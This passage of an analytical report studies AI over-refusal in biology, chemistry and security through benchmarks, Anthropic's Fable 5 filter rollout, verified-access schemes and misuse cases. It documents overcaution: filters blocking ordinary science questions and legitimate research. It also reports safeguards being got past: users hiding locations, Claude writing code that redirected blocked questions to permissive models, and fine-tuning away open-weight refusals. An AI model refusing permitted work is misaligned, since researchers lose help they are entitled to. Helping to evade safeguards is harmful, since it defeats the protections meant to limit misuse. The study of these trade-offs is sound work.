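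The figure of 22,000 also assumes that the model refuses a fifth of all legitimate questions, but benchmark questions are mostly closer to danger than the questions people usually ask. If only 5% of legitimate questions are that close, and the model answers all the others, it blocks about 1,100 harmless questions for each dangerous one.

A model's J also depends on what the researchers count as dangerous. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 17% of the RefusalBench prompts about toxins and regulated pathogens, which gives it a J of 0.13. Weidener and colleagues also wrote 15 prompts that openly ask for something harmful, and the model refused these 96% of the time. If these prompts are used as the dangerous set instead, its J is 0.92. The paper mainly uses the lower score, while the live leaderboard, Applied Scientific Intelligence's *RefusalBench*, uses the higher one.

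The leaderboard's version is fairer to researchers. The toxin and pathogen prompts describe legitimate research, and one asks for a protein that binds a bacterial toxin, which could be the first step towards an antidote. A model shouldn't earn credit for refusing that. But 15 openly harmful prompts are a very easy test, since a real attacker would usually hide their purpose.

### Why the benchmarks disagree

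The results differ widely for five models that took both question-and-answer tests. The BioTIER figures for GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.20 come from their first run, in May.

| Model | BioTIER: dangerous refused | BioTIER: harmless refused | BioTIER: J | RefusalBench: toxins and regulated pathogens refused | RefusalBench: human proteins refused | RefusalBench: J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.4% | 23.7% | 0.73 | 100% | 32.3% | 0.68 |
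| Claude Opus 4.7 | 95.5% | 21.3% | 0.74 | 100% | 76.6% | 0.23 |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.2% | 2–5% | About 0.77 | 81.7% | 3.0% | 0.79 |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.2% | About 2% or less | About 0.66 | 87.7% | 57.9% | 0.30 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Below 30% | About 2% or less | Below 0.30 | 95.3% | 91.5% | 0.04 |

The choice of questions probably explains most of the difference. BioTIER's harmless questions tend to be short and conceptual, whereas most RefusalBench prompts are requests for a working procedure. The type of request strongly affects how often some filters refuse. Anthropic's models refused 10.1% of requests to predict the structure of a human protein but 83.6% of requests to design an enzyme, although all the targets were harmless.

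The teams also drew the line between correct refusal and over-refusal in different places. When a virologist without verified access asks about a general method of engineering viruses, Marshall and colleagues count a refusal as correct. The right to science does not depend on credentials, so some of these refusals would still need a justification. Wintermute and colleagues are more inclined to count a refusal as over-refusal, though they acknowledge that an ideal agent might refuse some of their routine tasks. But every such task comes from published work, so a filter that blocks one is stricter than the journals that published the work.

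SecureBio and LatchBio both have interests that may have influenced their choice of questions, but those interests do not make their counts wrong. SecureBio works on preventing biological attacks, and its funders include several AI companies, though it reports that they had no role in the research. LatchBio, which produced BioSecBench-Refusal with American Wetware, builds software for biologists. In LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology*, one of the senior authors describes working with frontier AI as a "daily experience" of frustration.

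Longer tasks also give a model more opportunities to refuse. If each of ten steps has a 2% chance of setting off a filter, and the chances are independent, about 18% of tasks will fail. A model that looks nearly faultless on single questions can therefore be unreliable as an agent.

It also matters whether the model or the developer's filter refuses. In BioSecBench-Refusal, the filter stopped GPT-5.5 on 40% of routine tasks, while the model itself declined only 4%. Wintermute and colleagues suspect that filters react mainly to words such as "pathogen", because agents that refused many routine tasks also refused many concealed hazards (correlation 0.91). Such a filter can block antivenom research and miss a toxin in a data file. When the researchers asked agents to judge whether a task was safe instead of doing it, GPT-5.5 and Grok correctly rejected 14.5% to 19.6% of the hazards, compared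 with 13% when asked to do the tasks. This is weak evidence that reasoning helps, because filters stopped so many runs that few were left to compare.

Filters also make it harder to say what a researcher has tested. Weidener and colleagues found that 99.8% of refusals by Anthropic's models had the same recorded reason, and they conclude they measured Anthropic's service as a whole, not the underlying model. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* describes evaluators disagreeing over how to score a model that handed about 8% of one index's tasks to a weaker model. Kimi K2.6's scores are so far apart that how researchers accessed the model may have affected them, but neither paper explains the gap.

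The services also keep changing. When Marshall and colleagues repeated their test on four models on 2 July, Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 73.5% of the dangerous questions, up from 45.5%. The refusal rate fell from 67.2% to 52.3% for GPT-5.5 and from 80.2% to 68.0% for Grok 4.20, and stayed at about 95% for Claude Opus 4.8. No model's answer rate on the harmless questions moved by more than about two percentage points. A court relying on dangerous-question scores from May could have been wrong about three of the four models by July.

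### Comparable tests in chemistry and computer security

The closest equivalent in chemistry is *onepot-Bench 0* (Wang, Tyrin and Boiko, 2026), from a company that is automating laboratory work. It asked eleven models how to make 282 substances, including harmless compounds, controlled drugs, explosives and chemical weapons. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 refused about 95% of the requests for harmless compounds, while DeepSeek V4 Flash refused almost nothing.

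The researchers score each model by multiplying the share of harmless requests it answers by the share of controlled ones it refuses, then taking the square root. Like J, this score penalises a model that treats every request alike. GPT-5.5 scored highest, at about 85%, and Claude Fable 5 scored 84%. GPT-5.5 was the best at telling harmless chemicals from controlled ones even though it refused more than half of the harmless protein requests, which is a good reason not to generalise from one science to another.

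GPT-5.5's score fell to about 67% on a separate set of 201 designer drugs, most of them less familiar relatives of controlled substances, while Fable 5 scored about 80%. Wang and colleagues suggest that some models may have memorised which substances are controlled without learning what makes a substance harmful. Refusal rates also depended on how a prompt identified the same molecule. Some refusals that raise a model's score are not clearly right, because the controlled set includes substances banned in sport, some of which are ordinary medicines.

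Some chemistry refusals are hard to defend on any view. Fable 5 declined 38 to 75 of 800 questions about basic properties such as molecular weight, and it declined more when it reasoned longer. In *Benchmark for Assessing Olfactory Perception of Large Language Models* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 refused to say whether a few hazardous compounds have a smell. The other developers' models all answered, as did the earlier Opus 4.5.

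Models can also identify a danger and help anyway. *ChemGuard-MS* (2026) reports that 22 models mentioned legal controls in 64.9% of their answers that identified risky compounds, but did not reliably go on to refuse further help. A developer that measured only whether its model mentioned these controls would overestimate its safeguards.

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 2,390 real prompts from a competition in which American students defend computer systems against professional attackers. The models refused 12.2% of the prompts, a figure that includes evasive or deliberately vague answers. The rate was 43.8% for system hardening, which means closing weaknesses before an attacker finds them. The models date from 2024, so the figures are mainly of historical interest. The study included no malicious prompts, so J can't be calculated.

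Models refused 21.8% of prompts in which students said they had permission, compared with 11.6% of the others. When the researchers removed the claim of permission from those prompts, the refusal rate fell to 13.7%. There is good reason not to trust such a claim, because an attacker can type the same words, but treating it as a sign of bad intent penalizes honest users for explaining themselves. Developers can avoid this problem with verified access, which checks permission outside the conversation.

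*A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes judging a request by what it would contribute to an attack, how much damage could follow, how much it helps defenders, how often legitimate users need it, and how technically complex it is. Including how often legitimate users ask is sensible because it accounts for the rarity of dangerous questions, which J leaves out. The framework also addresses an inconsistency in which three leading models refused one request and accepted another that differed only in its introduction.

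### Better discrimination and the necessity test

A stricter filter is hard to call necessary if the developer can block as many dangerous questions while refusing fewer harmless ones. The clearest comparison is between two models from the same company, Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.7. Both refused every RefusalBench prompt about toxins and regulated pathogens, but the refusal rate for prompts about human proteins rose from 32.9% with Opus 4.5 to 76.6% with Opus 4.7. Of the 23 prompts that Opus 4.7 refused in most attempts but Opus 4.5 did not, 21 concerned human proteins.

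Marshall and colleagues note that Anthropic judged Opus 4.7 effectively unchanged from Opus 4.6 in the relevant biological abilities, and Opus 4.6 refused only 33.3% of the human-protein prompts. The principle that more capable models need stricter safeguards is reasonable, but it therefore does little to justify Opus 4.7's wider filter. A better defense is that the filter may catch disguised requests or jailbreaks, which RefusalBench did not test, but Anthropic would need to produce its own evidence of that. On the live leaderboard, the later Opus 4.8 refuses 57% of the human-protein prompts, although some of its judges were different.

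Comparisons between companies are less clear. Grok 4.20 refused all 15 openly harmful prompts, as Opus 4.7 did, and only 3% of the prompts about human proteins. But on BioTIER's broader set of dangerous questions, it refused 80.2% in May and 68.0% in July, while the strictest Claude models refused about 95%. Because Grok's safeguards do not work as well, they do not prove that Anthropic's filters are unnecessary under the usual test. They would be stronger evidence under the UN Committee's stricter version of that test.

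Gemini 3.1 Pro provides the best evidence that the trade-off is not fixed. Between May and July, it began refusing far more dangerous questions while answering almost as many harmless ones as before. Further improvement may mean refusing more harmless questions, since Gemini began by refusing few dangerous ones, and the strictest models make most of their mistakes on questions close to the boundary between harmless and dangerous.

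### Open-weight models and the suitability test

Whether refusals are suitable depends partly on what open-weight models will answer. The strictest open-weight model in BioTIER refused only 47.1% of the dangerous questions. The most permissive model tested, also open-weight, answered 379 of the 398. Marshall and colleagues warn of "model shopping", in which an attacker tries several models until one answers, but an attacker who started with the most permissive model would rarely need to try another.

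Better refusal training for open-weight models would not remove this problem. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that developers cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it, and that users can bypass its safeguards by training it further. Marshall and colleagues recommend leaving the most dangerous material out of the training data. That is harder to undo than a refusal, although someone who has the material could still give it to the model.

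Open-weight models help honest researchers in the same way. *Asking open models about molecular biology* (Constantinides and Quick, 2026) tested several models on how a plant-based soap helps remove human cells from patients' samples so a laboratory can look for microbes. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. Four open-weight models answered for between 4 and 99 cents. Quick, a molecular biologist, scored their answers between 60% and 85%, and scored Claude Opus 5's answer 75%. The test was a single question, which Quick also wrote. Still, if open-weight models are good enough to make a refusal ineffective, they also make it less of a burden for anyone who knows how to use them.

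Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones in ability. SecureBio repeats the figure and concludes that even the strongest closed safeguards offer "little practical security" if capable, permissive open models are freely available. That may be too pessimistic, because BioTIER records whether a model gives the substance requested, but not whether the answer is correct or would help anyone carry out an attack. The 379 answers are so an upper limit on the dangerous help available from that model.

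A four-month delay can also be valuable when a closed model gains a new ability. As Douglas argued about delayed discoveries, defenders can use the time, for instance to fix software or improve the screening of DNA orders. The delay protects much less against an ability that open-weight models already have.

Another reason to refuse is that it makes help harder to get. Some people will give up after a refusal or unknowingly choose a worse model. An attacker who needs the best available help will have to settle for the standard of older models. However, Constantinides and Quick reached their open-weight models through an ordinary online service, so getting text answers elsewhere can take very little extra effort.

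Refusals can even weaken security. The Counterfactual's *The Open-Weight Problem* notes that nobody can normally monitor a model running on a user's own computer. A developer that refuses a suspicious question and keeps watching the account may learn something useful, but it loses that chance if the user moves to a private model. This is a reason to combine refusals with monitoring, but it doesn't justify giving the attacker an answer.

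The essay *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* makes a much stronger claim for closed safeguards. Its author guesses that releasing open-weight models able to help amateurs significantly would kill around 100,000 more people a year on average than having only well-guarded closed models. If this is even roughly right, closed safeguards are extremely valuable until somebody releases an equally capable open model, and much less valuable afterwards.

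Refusals that cause a useful delay would probably pass the suitability test. The case for them is strongest for abilities that only closed models have. A developer would struggle to show that refusing a routine question protects anyone when several open-weight models answer it correctly for a few cents.

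## What happened when the safeguards were put into use

In June 2026 Anthropic released a model that would answer almost no biology questions itself, even routine ones. The company did this deliberately and later explained why, so the case is unusually well documented.

### The launch of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic launched two versions of the same model on 9 June. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 went to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers, with some safeguards lifted. Everyone else could use Claude Fable 5, which passed almost all biology questions, and certain questions about chemistry and computer security, to an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8.

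The website Silicon Canals describes tests by The Verge and Business Insider in which the question "What are mitochondria" went to Opus 4.8, as did questions about mRNA vaccines, prions and the basic mechanisms of cancer. A researcher at the Institute for Disease Modeling, part of the Gates Foundation, reported that more or less the first message of new sessions in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, triggered the filter. Constantin adds that some users' sessions stopped mid-task.

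Anthropic's early figure sounds much milder. In Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026), the company reported that at least 95% of Fable sessions ran without any fallback. Both accounts can be true, because if 4% of sessions involve biology, a filter can stop all of them and leave 96% of sessions untouched. The company's figure mostly reflects how rarely its customers ask about biology. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the model-testing firm Vals AI found a refusal rate of nearly 100% on biology and security questions.

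A small outside test, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, gave Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 120 harmless multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a standard set of exam questions, with 15 from each of eight subjects. Opus 4.8 answered them all, while Fable 5's filter blocked 43 (36%), including one about natural selection in giraffes. The filter blocked all 15 questions on high-school biology, 11 on virology, 9 on college chemistry and 8 on college medicine, but none on computer security, mathematics, philosophy or econometrics.

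The 36% figure depends on how many biology questions the testers chose to include, so it cannot be used to estimate how often Fable blocked harmless questions in general. The results by subject are more useful. Fable blocked all 15 school biology questions, so the true blocking rate for questions of this kind was very probably above 75%. The testers also point out that the filter was stricter on school biology than on virology, but this is less certain. If the filter treated the two subjects alike, a gap of four questions would still arise by chance about one time in ten.

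In August, Anthropic explained in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) why it had released Fable 5 with an imprecise filter. Its tests had indicated that the model could beat experts at some complex biological tasks and give a malicious user "significant uplift". Harmful and useful requests can also look alike. To make a live vaccine, scientists have to grow the pathogen it protects against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came out of research on snake venom. A more precise filter would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

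The best of these reasons is that everybody outside biology got the better model sooner, while biologists were no worse off in June than in May because Opus 4.8 still answered them. The fallback also softened the block a good deal. In Vals AI's tests, Fable 5 scored 93% on a set of graduate-level science questions when Opus 4.8 answered the questions it refused, and 56% when refusals counted as wrong answers. So a student using the ordinary app lost very little, but a researcher whose own software called Fable directly, with no fallback set up, got no answer when Fable refused.

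Anthropic also cites a US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain biological and chemical weapons programmes. This does little to justify a filter broad enough to block school biology, because a state with a weapons programme employs biologists who already know it. Blocking such basic questions makes sense only as a safety margin to avoid missing dangerous ones.

### The August revision

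On 6 August Anthropic replaced the filter. It rewrote the rules the classifier learns from, consulted experts inside and outside the company, and retrained the classifier on new examples. In the company's tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85%. Fable 5 would now explain laboratory results, symptoms and coursework, and help doctors with more clinical questions. It still passed questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design to another model, by then the newer Opus 5, and Anthropic conceded that it "isn't yet usable for professional biology research and drug development".

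Anthropic describes the questions it stopped blocking as part of a "safety margin", meaning they were very likely harmless but the old filter blocked them as a precaution. For two months, the company knowingly blocked questions it did not consider dangerous because it could not yet reliably separate them from those it did. It is debatable whether it could have done better in June. It already had a narrower filter on Opus 4.8, which let all 120 exam questions through. Anthropic could answer that a filter good enough for a weaker model would miss too much on a stronger one, which is a reasonable argument for blocking questions about virology but a much less reasonable one for blocking questions about giraffes.

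Anthropic did not give the starting number for the 85% reduction, so readers cannot tell how many harmless questions the filter still stops. IntuitionLabs' *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026), a consultancy's guide, reports that total fallbacks fell by about 67% on the Claude.ai chat service but only 7% on the developer platform. If biology fallbacks fell by roughly 85% on both, they had made up nearly 80% of all fallbacks on the chat service and under 10% on the developer platform. Most of the people affected by the broad filter would then have been ordinary users with a question.

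A looser filter may also let more dangerous questions through. Anthropic reported that the new filter would still "generally" catch harmful and dual-use research content, but did not give the share it missed. Readers can therefore compare the two filters only on how often they block legitimate questions, and only in relative terms.

### The newer models

Anthropic has since loosened its security filter further, while leaving its restrictions on research biology almost unchanged. It released Fable 5.1 on 1 September and reports in *Made with Fable 5.1* that the security filter intervenes about 60% less often in an average Claude Code session. Users can now ask the model to find weaknesses in software. The model still passes requests for exploits (programs that take advantage of a weakness) and penetration testing (in which a security team tries to break into a system with the owner's permission)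 to an Opus model.

Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* gives the same current rules for Fable 5, 5.1 and the newest version, 5.2. Anthropic does not recommend any of them for professional biology. The classifiers check everything the model reads, including uploaded files and search results, so a paper that a student attaches can trigger a block even if her question is innocent. Customers who pay by usage are charged for biology requests that the filter blocks before the model has written anything, even when the request is legitimate, but not for security requests blocked at the same point. Anthropic says the charge discourages coordinated attacks on the filter and applies where false alarms are rarest.

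Fable does not do molecular design, and the company's own experiments give some idea of what biologists are missing as a result. Mythos 5.1 designed small proteins to bind to 12 targets, a common first step in developing a drug. Two outside organisations tested the designs, and nearly half worked, compared with a typical rate of 10–15%.

Losing Mythos may matter less than that comparison suggests. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports a similar design test in which the newest Mythos scored 85.1% and Opus 5.5, with its safeguards off, scored 82.6%. A biologist doing this kind of work would be almost as well served by an unfiltered Opus model. Anthropic's filters on its Opus models could therefore be both the larger obstacle to research and the larger protection against misuse.

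### Verified access for biologists

Researchers who need more can apply to Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program, which offers Mythos models with safeguards adapted to professional research. Anthropic developed the program with the US government and had enrolled a first group of participants by September. At that point only US organisations could use Mythos 5.1, though Anthropic was discussing foreign partners with the government. Life scientists can now apply for Mythos 5.2 as well. IntuitionLabs notes that Anthropic has described the vetting only in general terms, which makes it hard for a laboratory to judge its chances before applying.

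The government has had power over who gets these models. Anthropic withdrew Mythos 5 after its launch, then restored access for some US organisations after the government lifted export controls and gave its approval.

OpenAI publishes much more about what it asks of applicants. *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* limits the programme to organisations. The person applying must prove their identity, affiliation and authority to apply, and the research must fit the institution's mission. Approved uses range from vaccine development to supervised teaching. OpenAI also asks applicants to confirm that they have channels for reporting misconduct, controls against insider misuse, and a named person who oversees access. The organisation must report suspected misuse within 24 hours and pay OpenAI's costs if misuse leads to third-party claims.

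OpenAI accepts organisations with a business agreement as users of GPT-Rosalind, its specialist life-science model. *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes a separate academic plan open only to laboratories at US universities. OpenAI also pays for some developers of defences against biological threats to use the model, as it announced in *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*.

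OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* covers select institutions with service agreements. For approved users, OpenAI still blocks help with weaponisation and monitors for abuse. It also concedes that its ordinary safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers".

Dealing with organisations makes sense because a university can notice that a member of staff is behaving strangely and cut off their access, whereas someone working alone has no colleague to raise the alarm. This matters most if the danger comes from trained people. But the conditions for access are written for an institution with lawyers, a security officer and a contract with OpenAI.

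### Verified access for security researchers

Anthropic's main security scheme began in April 2026, when, according to its *Project Glasswing* (2026), it gave Claude Mythos Preview to eleven outside organisations, including Apple, Microsoft, Google and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software. It also promised up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. The scheme grew in June, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing to 150 organizations in more than 15 countries*. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic and US government partners were focusing further access on organisations that protect critical infrastructure and meet strict security requirements.

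In October Anthropic expanded its Cyber Verification Program into three tiers, and Glasswing members moved into the Specialized Access tier. Security teams can apply for the tier that suits their work, so a firm no longer has to be on Anthropic's original list.

Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argues that such schemes give AI companies a say in which defenders get the strongest tools. This concern is fair because Glasswing's first partners included CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which sell security products, while small competitors without Mythos had to find flaws with weaker models. Opening applications reduces that advantage if Anthropic judges small and large firms by the same standard.

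| Programme | Who qualifies | What the developer checks | Monitoring | Route after a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life Sciences Verification Program (Anthropic) | Vetted life scientists, with US organisations first | Professional research use; few details published | Prompts and answers kept for 30 days by default | No formal appeal described |
| Trusted Access for Biology Research (OpenAI) | Organisations only | Identity, affiliation, purpose and controls on insiders | By OpenAI and the organisation's own named lead | No formal appeal in the terms |
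| GPT-Rosalind (OpenAI) | Organisations with business agreements; US university laboratories | Legitimate, beneficial research and safeguards against misuse | Safety and compliance requirements apply to approved users | Possible access in future |
| Glasswing and the Cyber Verification Program (Anthropic) | Keepers of critical software, and now other security teams | Defensive purpose and, for Mythos, security controls | As for life scientists, with exceptions for some existing customers | No formal appeal described |

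### Monitoring and appeals

Since June, Anthropic has kept what people send to its Mythos-class models and what the models reply for 30 days, according to its *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*. This is awkward for a hospital with patient records or a company with an unfiled patent. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, reports that a different arrangement, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, entered public testing in November. The customer stores the data on its own cloud systems, where automated checks for misuse run, and by default the customer does any human review.

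The new arrangement could let institutions use the strongest models where their secrecy rules had prevented it. Its weakness is that the customer may be the one planning misuse. If the head of a small firm is doing so, the human reviewer works for that person, which leaves only the automated checks to catch it.

Users have few ways to contest a decision. Someone blocked on Fable can rewrite the message, choose another model or press "Send feedback". Anthropic uses the feedback to improve the filter but does not promise a reply. OpenAI can suspend an organisation's biology access at its "sole discretion" and without a refund. The German stadium ruling would require a factual reason and normally a hearing. Anthropic tells Fable users that a safeguard fired and labels each answer with the model that wrote it, which gives them a rough reason but no hearing.

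The reason given for a block can also be misleading. Anthropic accepts in its *Usage Policy* that a block "does not by itself indicate a violation". Yet the testers who asked about giraffes in Claude Code were told in an error message that their request appeared to violate that policy. A student who believed the message might stop asking, and no count of complaints would include her question.

A researcher who is refused access cannot easily test the developer's claim that the model is too dangerous to share. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* criticises Anthropic for disclosing no outside assessment of that model's chemical and biological risks, although the company had given outsiders a version of the model to examine for other dangers. An outside review could confirm that the evidence supports the restriction without publishing anything hazardous.

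### What working scientists report

Posts in an OpenAI user forum, under the heading *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, describe how the filters affect individual researchers. The first writer, a biomedical researcher, left OpenAI's Codex tool working overnight before a deadline in August and found that it had stopped with a biosecurity warning. The researcher had complained about blocked laboratory protocols a year earlier. The researcher also worries about scientists in Brazil and other countries where equipment and software are already scarce, because AI tools could have reduced that disadvantage.

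A virologist in Taiwan pays for a personal account because the university has no budget for an institutional one. The programme requires an institutional account, and the automated help service kept sending the virologist back to the start of the application. The thread also includes a complaint about a blocked question on whether enterovirus infection changes the acidity inside a cell.

Users in rich countries have had similar problems. An immunology doctoral student in the United States, whose department pays for a personal subscription, estimates that the restrictions affect half of their work. Another user could not get a finished manuscript proofread. A diabetes researcher complains of constant delays and occasional blocks on harmless requests.

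These accounts come from individuals who were annoyed enough to write, so they cannot show how often biologists run into trouble. Nobody has checked who the writers are or seen most of the blocked requests, and some requests may have been closer to dangerous work than the writers admit. But the Taiwanese virologist and the American student both object that individuals cannot apply, and they are right, because OpenAI's terms restrict the programme to organisations.

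### Who verification leaves out

Verified access reduces the overall harm a broad filter does to science, but most of the benefit goes to people who already have advantages. Suppose a laboratory in Boston and another in Ghana study the same virus, and a full-strength model cuts a three-week analysis to three days. If only the Boston group has access, it will probably publish first and win the next grant, which makes it look even more trustworthy when it applies again. The laboratory in Ghana falls behind even though its tools are no worse than before.

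The gap could also become politically harder to close. Developers are most likely to listen to criticism from large institutions and well-known scientists, who have less reason to demand a better filter for everyone else once they have access themselves. This effect has not yet been documented, and Anthropic did loosen the general filter in August, before most biologists had any other route.

Scrapping verification would take the better model away from the Boston laboratory without helping anyone the scheme leaves out. Widening the scheme would be better, and the doctoral student proposes doing so through a yearly check on individuals, using identity documents, transcripts, grant numbers and published papers. But even this proposal favours US citizens. The student suggests a background check that would be easy for them, and apologises to colleagues abroad.

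National academies, scientific societies or universities without a contract could vouch for researchers instead. They would know local institutions better than a company in San Francisco does. More routes to access would mean more chances for forged documents, so a sensible scheme would give newly vouched-for researchers the answers their stated project needs and keep the most hazardous answers for supervised laboratories. If governments help run the scheme, General Comment 25's rules against discrimination become more relevant.

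Anthropic already verifies many scientists for a different purpose. In August, its *Expanding support for scientists* announced 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions for academic and nonprofit research groups. Laboratory heads who prove their position can then add students and colleagues. The *Team plan for scientists terms* exclude commercial companies. Biologists and chemists who qualify still get only Opus models. Anthropic has some reason not to open everything to them, because proving that someone runs a university laboratory doesn't show that they supervise it well. It could still accept that proof for an intermediate level of access, which would spare small laboratories a second application designed for large ones.

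### Why withholding costs something different in computer security

An engineer who learns of a software flaw can fix it, and attackers can then no longer exploit it on updated systems. Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. Developers have patched both. If Anthropic had refused to let anyone use the model to look for flaws, both would have remained for the next attacker with a capable model to find.

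The reason for hiding a software flaw mostly disappears once the software's owners have fixed it and users have installed the update. But dangerous biological knowledge can remain dangerous for decades, because a new vaccine takes months at best and billions of people may need it.

Choosing whom to help first is also easier in security than in biology. Apple can repair its own software and the Linux Foundation can reach the people who maintain Linux, so Anthropic could pick partners by the software they maintain or support. Biology has no comparable list of partners, because the person who works out how to stop the next virus may be at a hospital, a university or a small company, in a country where no developer has verified anyone.

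Withholding a security tool from the public can give defenders time, but they have to use that time. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have Mythos-class models within six to twelve months, possibly without safeguards.

Defenders seem to be finding flaws faster than they can fix them. Tolomia (2026) reports in *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners* that Glasswing partners had identified more than 10,000 high or critical flaws by June. CyberScoop reports that people using Claude Security, a product then based on the public model Opus 4.8, had patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. The figures come from different programmes, so they can't be used to calculate the share of flaws that defenders have fixed.

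Attackers could take advantage of the backlog. CyberScoop also cites a joint report by three security organisations, the Cloud Security Alliance, the SANS Institute and OWASP, which predicts that attackers using AI will probably overwhelm organisations in the near term by finding and exploiting flaws faster than defenders can patch them.

Anthropic writes in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that the bottleneck is now verifying, disclosing and patching flaws. If so, stopping the public from finding more flaws harms defenders less than it would have a few years ago, while refusing to help confirm and repair known ones harms them more. Fable 5.1's rules are poorly suited to this situation because the model will find flaws but won't write exploits, and an engineer often has to write a small exploit to confirm that a reported flaw is real.

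The distinction still makes sense against attackers, since a working exploit saves them more effort than a report does. Anthropic has tried to avoid hindering defenders through the Cyber Verification Program, which it planned to extend to sorting and validating reported flaws. That helps a company's security team. Open-source maintainers can apply too, but many are volunteers, and a volunteer with fifty unconfirmed reports has to find time to apply before getting help with any of them.

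## Recorded misuse and expert forecasts of harm

Developers accept these drawbacks to prevent harm. The evidence that withholding knowledge prevents harm comes from records of people who misused AI models and from experts' estimates of what could happen.

### The biologists Anthropic banned

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes five cases in which biologists used Claude for work that could support a biological weapon. In all five, the biologists bypassed controls that block users in countries Anthropic does not serve. The company withheld their names and countries and does not claim that any of them intended harm.

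In the first case, a classifier worked as designed and blocked a request for help with a grant application to study what makes the chikungunya virus spread and evade immunity. The applicants seemed to be civilians, but they planned to work at a military institute. Their request came through a reseller's platform that served dozens of life scientists. Anthropic banned the accounts in May, but the research went on because the operator returned within days and sent biology questions to other companies' more permissive models. Claude wrote much of the code that redirected the questions, because the operator presented it as a fix for over-refusal.

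A bird flu researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. The filters confined the work to Anthropic's weakest models, and the company judged that these models gave mainly clerical help. In another case, Claude Opus 5 took about an hour to draft an entire grant application on how poxviruses evade immunity. The filter allowed it because the project aimed to weaken the virus. The last two researchers worked on venoms and toxins, largely for medical purposes, and the filter blocked little of their work. Anthropic had designed it to keep novices away from known weapons, not to stop experts from studying new molecules.

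Anthropic's account shows that scientists at state-linked institutions hid their locations to use its models. The connection to weapons is an inference, and outsiders can't check it without the details that Anthropic withheld. Hiding a location is weak evidence of bad intent, because anyone in an unsupported country has to do it to use Claude. Claude clearly saved these researchers time, but they had colleagues and laboratories, and nobody knows what they would have achieved without Claude.

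Anthropic also reviewed 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions. It found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. The company concludes that it can safely offer its models' strongest biological capabilities only through verified access. This follows from how hard it is to judge intent from a technical question, but scientists in unsupported countries could not apply for that access.

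### Computer crime

The harm is much better established in computer security. According to Anthropic, a group it links to Russian state espionage targeted more than 20 organisations and stole over 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a data-theft collective, stole more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider. In most of the operations Anthropic describes, the model carried out or coordinated parts of the attack.

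Anthropic judges that individuals used AI to run criminal campaigns that would have needed many skilled people a year earlier. This is an investigator's estimate with no control group, and the company acknowledges that such crime was widespread before AI. Still, a model that carries out an attack has clearly contributed more than one that edits a grant application.

The company found no malicious hacking through its Fable or Mythos models, which have stricter safeguards. That is encouraging but weak evidence, since Fable had been on sale for less than three months when the period under review ended, and few people had access to Mythos.

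Some misuse would escape any filter that checks one question at a time. A Russian buyer used Claude to obtain goods with civilian and military uses, and Anthropic notes that each request for a quote or a list of suppliers looked ordinary.

### Two shootings

On 17 April 2025 a gunman killed two people at Florida State University. A year later, after prosecutors had reviewed the suspect's conversations with ChatGPT, Florida opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI. Law360's *Fla. Probes OpenAI Over Alleged ChatGPT FSU Shooting Role* (2026) reports the state attorney general's allegation that ChatGPT gave specific tactical advice. Ars Technica's *Florida sues OpenAI, Sam Altman after multiple ChatGPT-linked murders* (2026) reports OpenAI's reply that ChatGPT only provided factual information and is not responsible.

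Both descriptions could be accurate, because a fact becomes tactical advice when someone is planning an attack. Whether the answers gave the gunman uplift depends on whether he could have found the same facts as easily with a search engine. Neither the attorney general's accusation nor OpenAI's reply settles that.

The second attack took place in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, on 10 February 2026, when a young woman killed eight people and then herself. OpenAI had banned her account in June 2025 over signs of possible violent intent. CP24 (2026) reports that OpenAI staff considered telling the police and decided against it. She then opened a second account, which the company discovered only after the police had named her (CFJC Today, *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account*, 2026).

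OpenAI has confirmed those facts, but the rest is alleged. Michigan Public's *Families sue OpenAI over Canadian mass shooter's use of ChatGPT* (2026) describes a claim that OpenAI was negligent in not reporting an account it had flagged for "gun violence activity and planning". The B.C. government (2026) also decided to sue over the failure to warn. Thirty more suits, filed in September, make the stronger claim that ChatGPT induced the attack, according to The Guardian (2026).

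If the families are right about the warning, a stricter refusal threshold would not have been the remedy. OpenAI had already cut the user off, and the important decision was whether to call the police. Unlike blocking a whole topic, reporting one person who seems to be planning violence also does not hinder science.

### The state lawsuits

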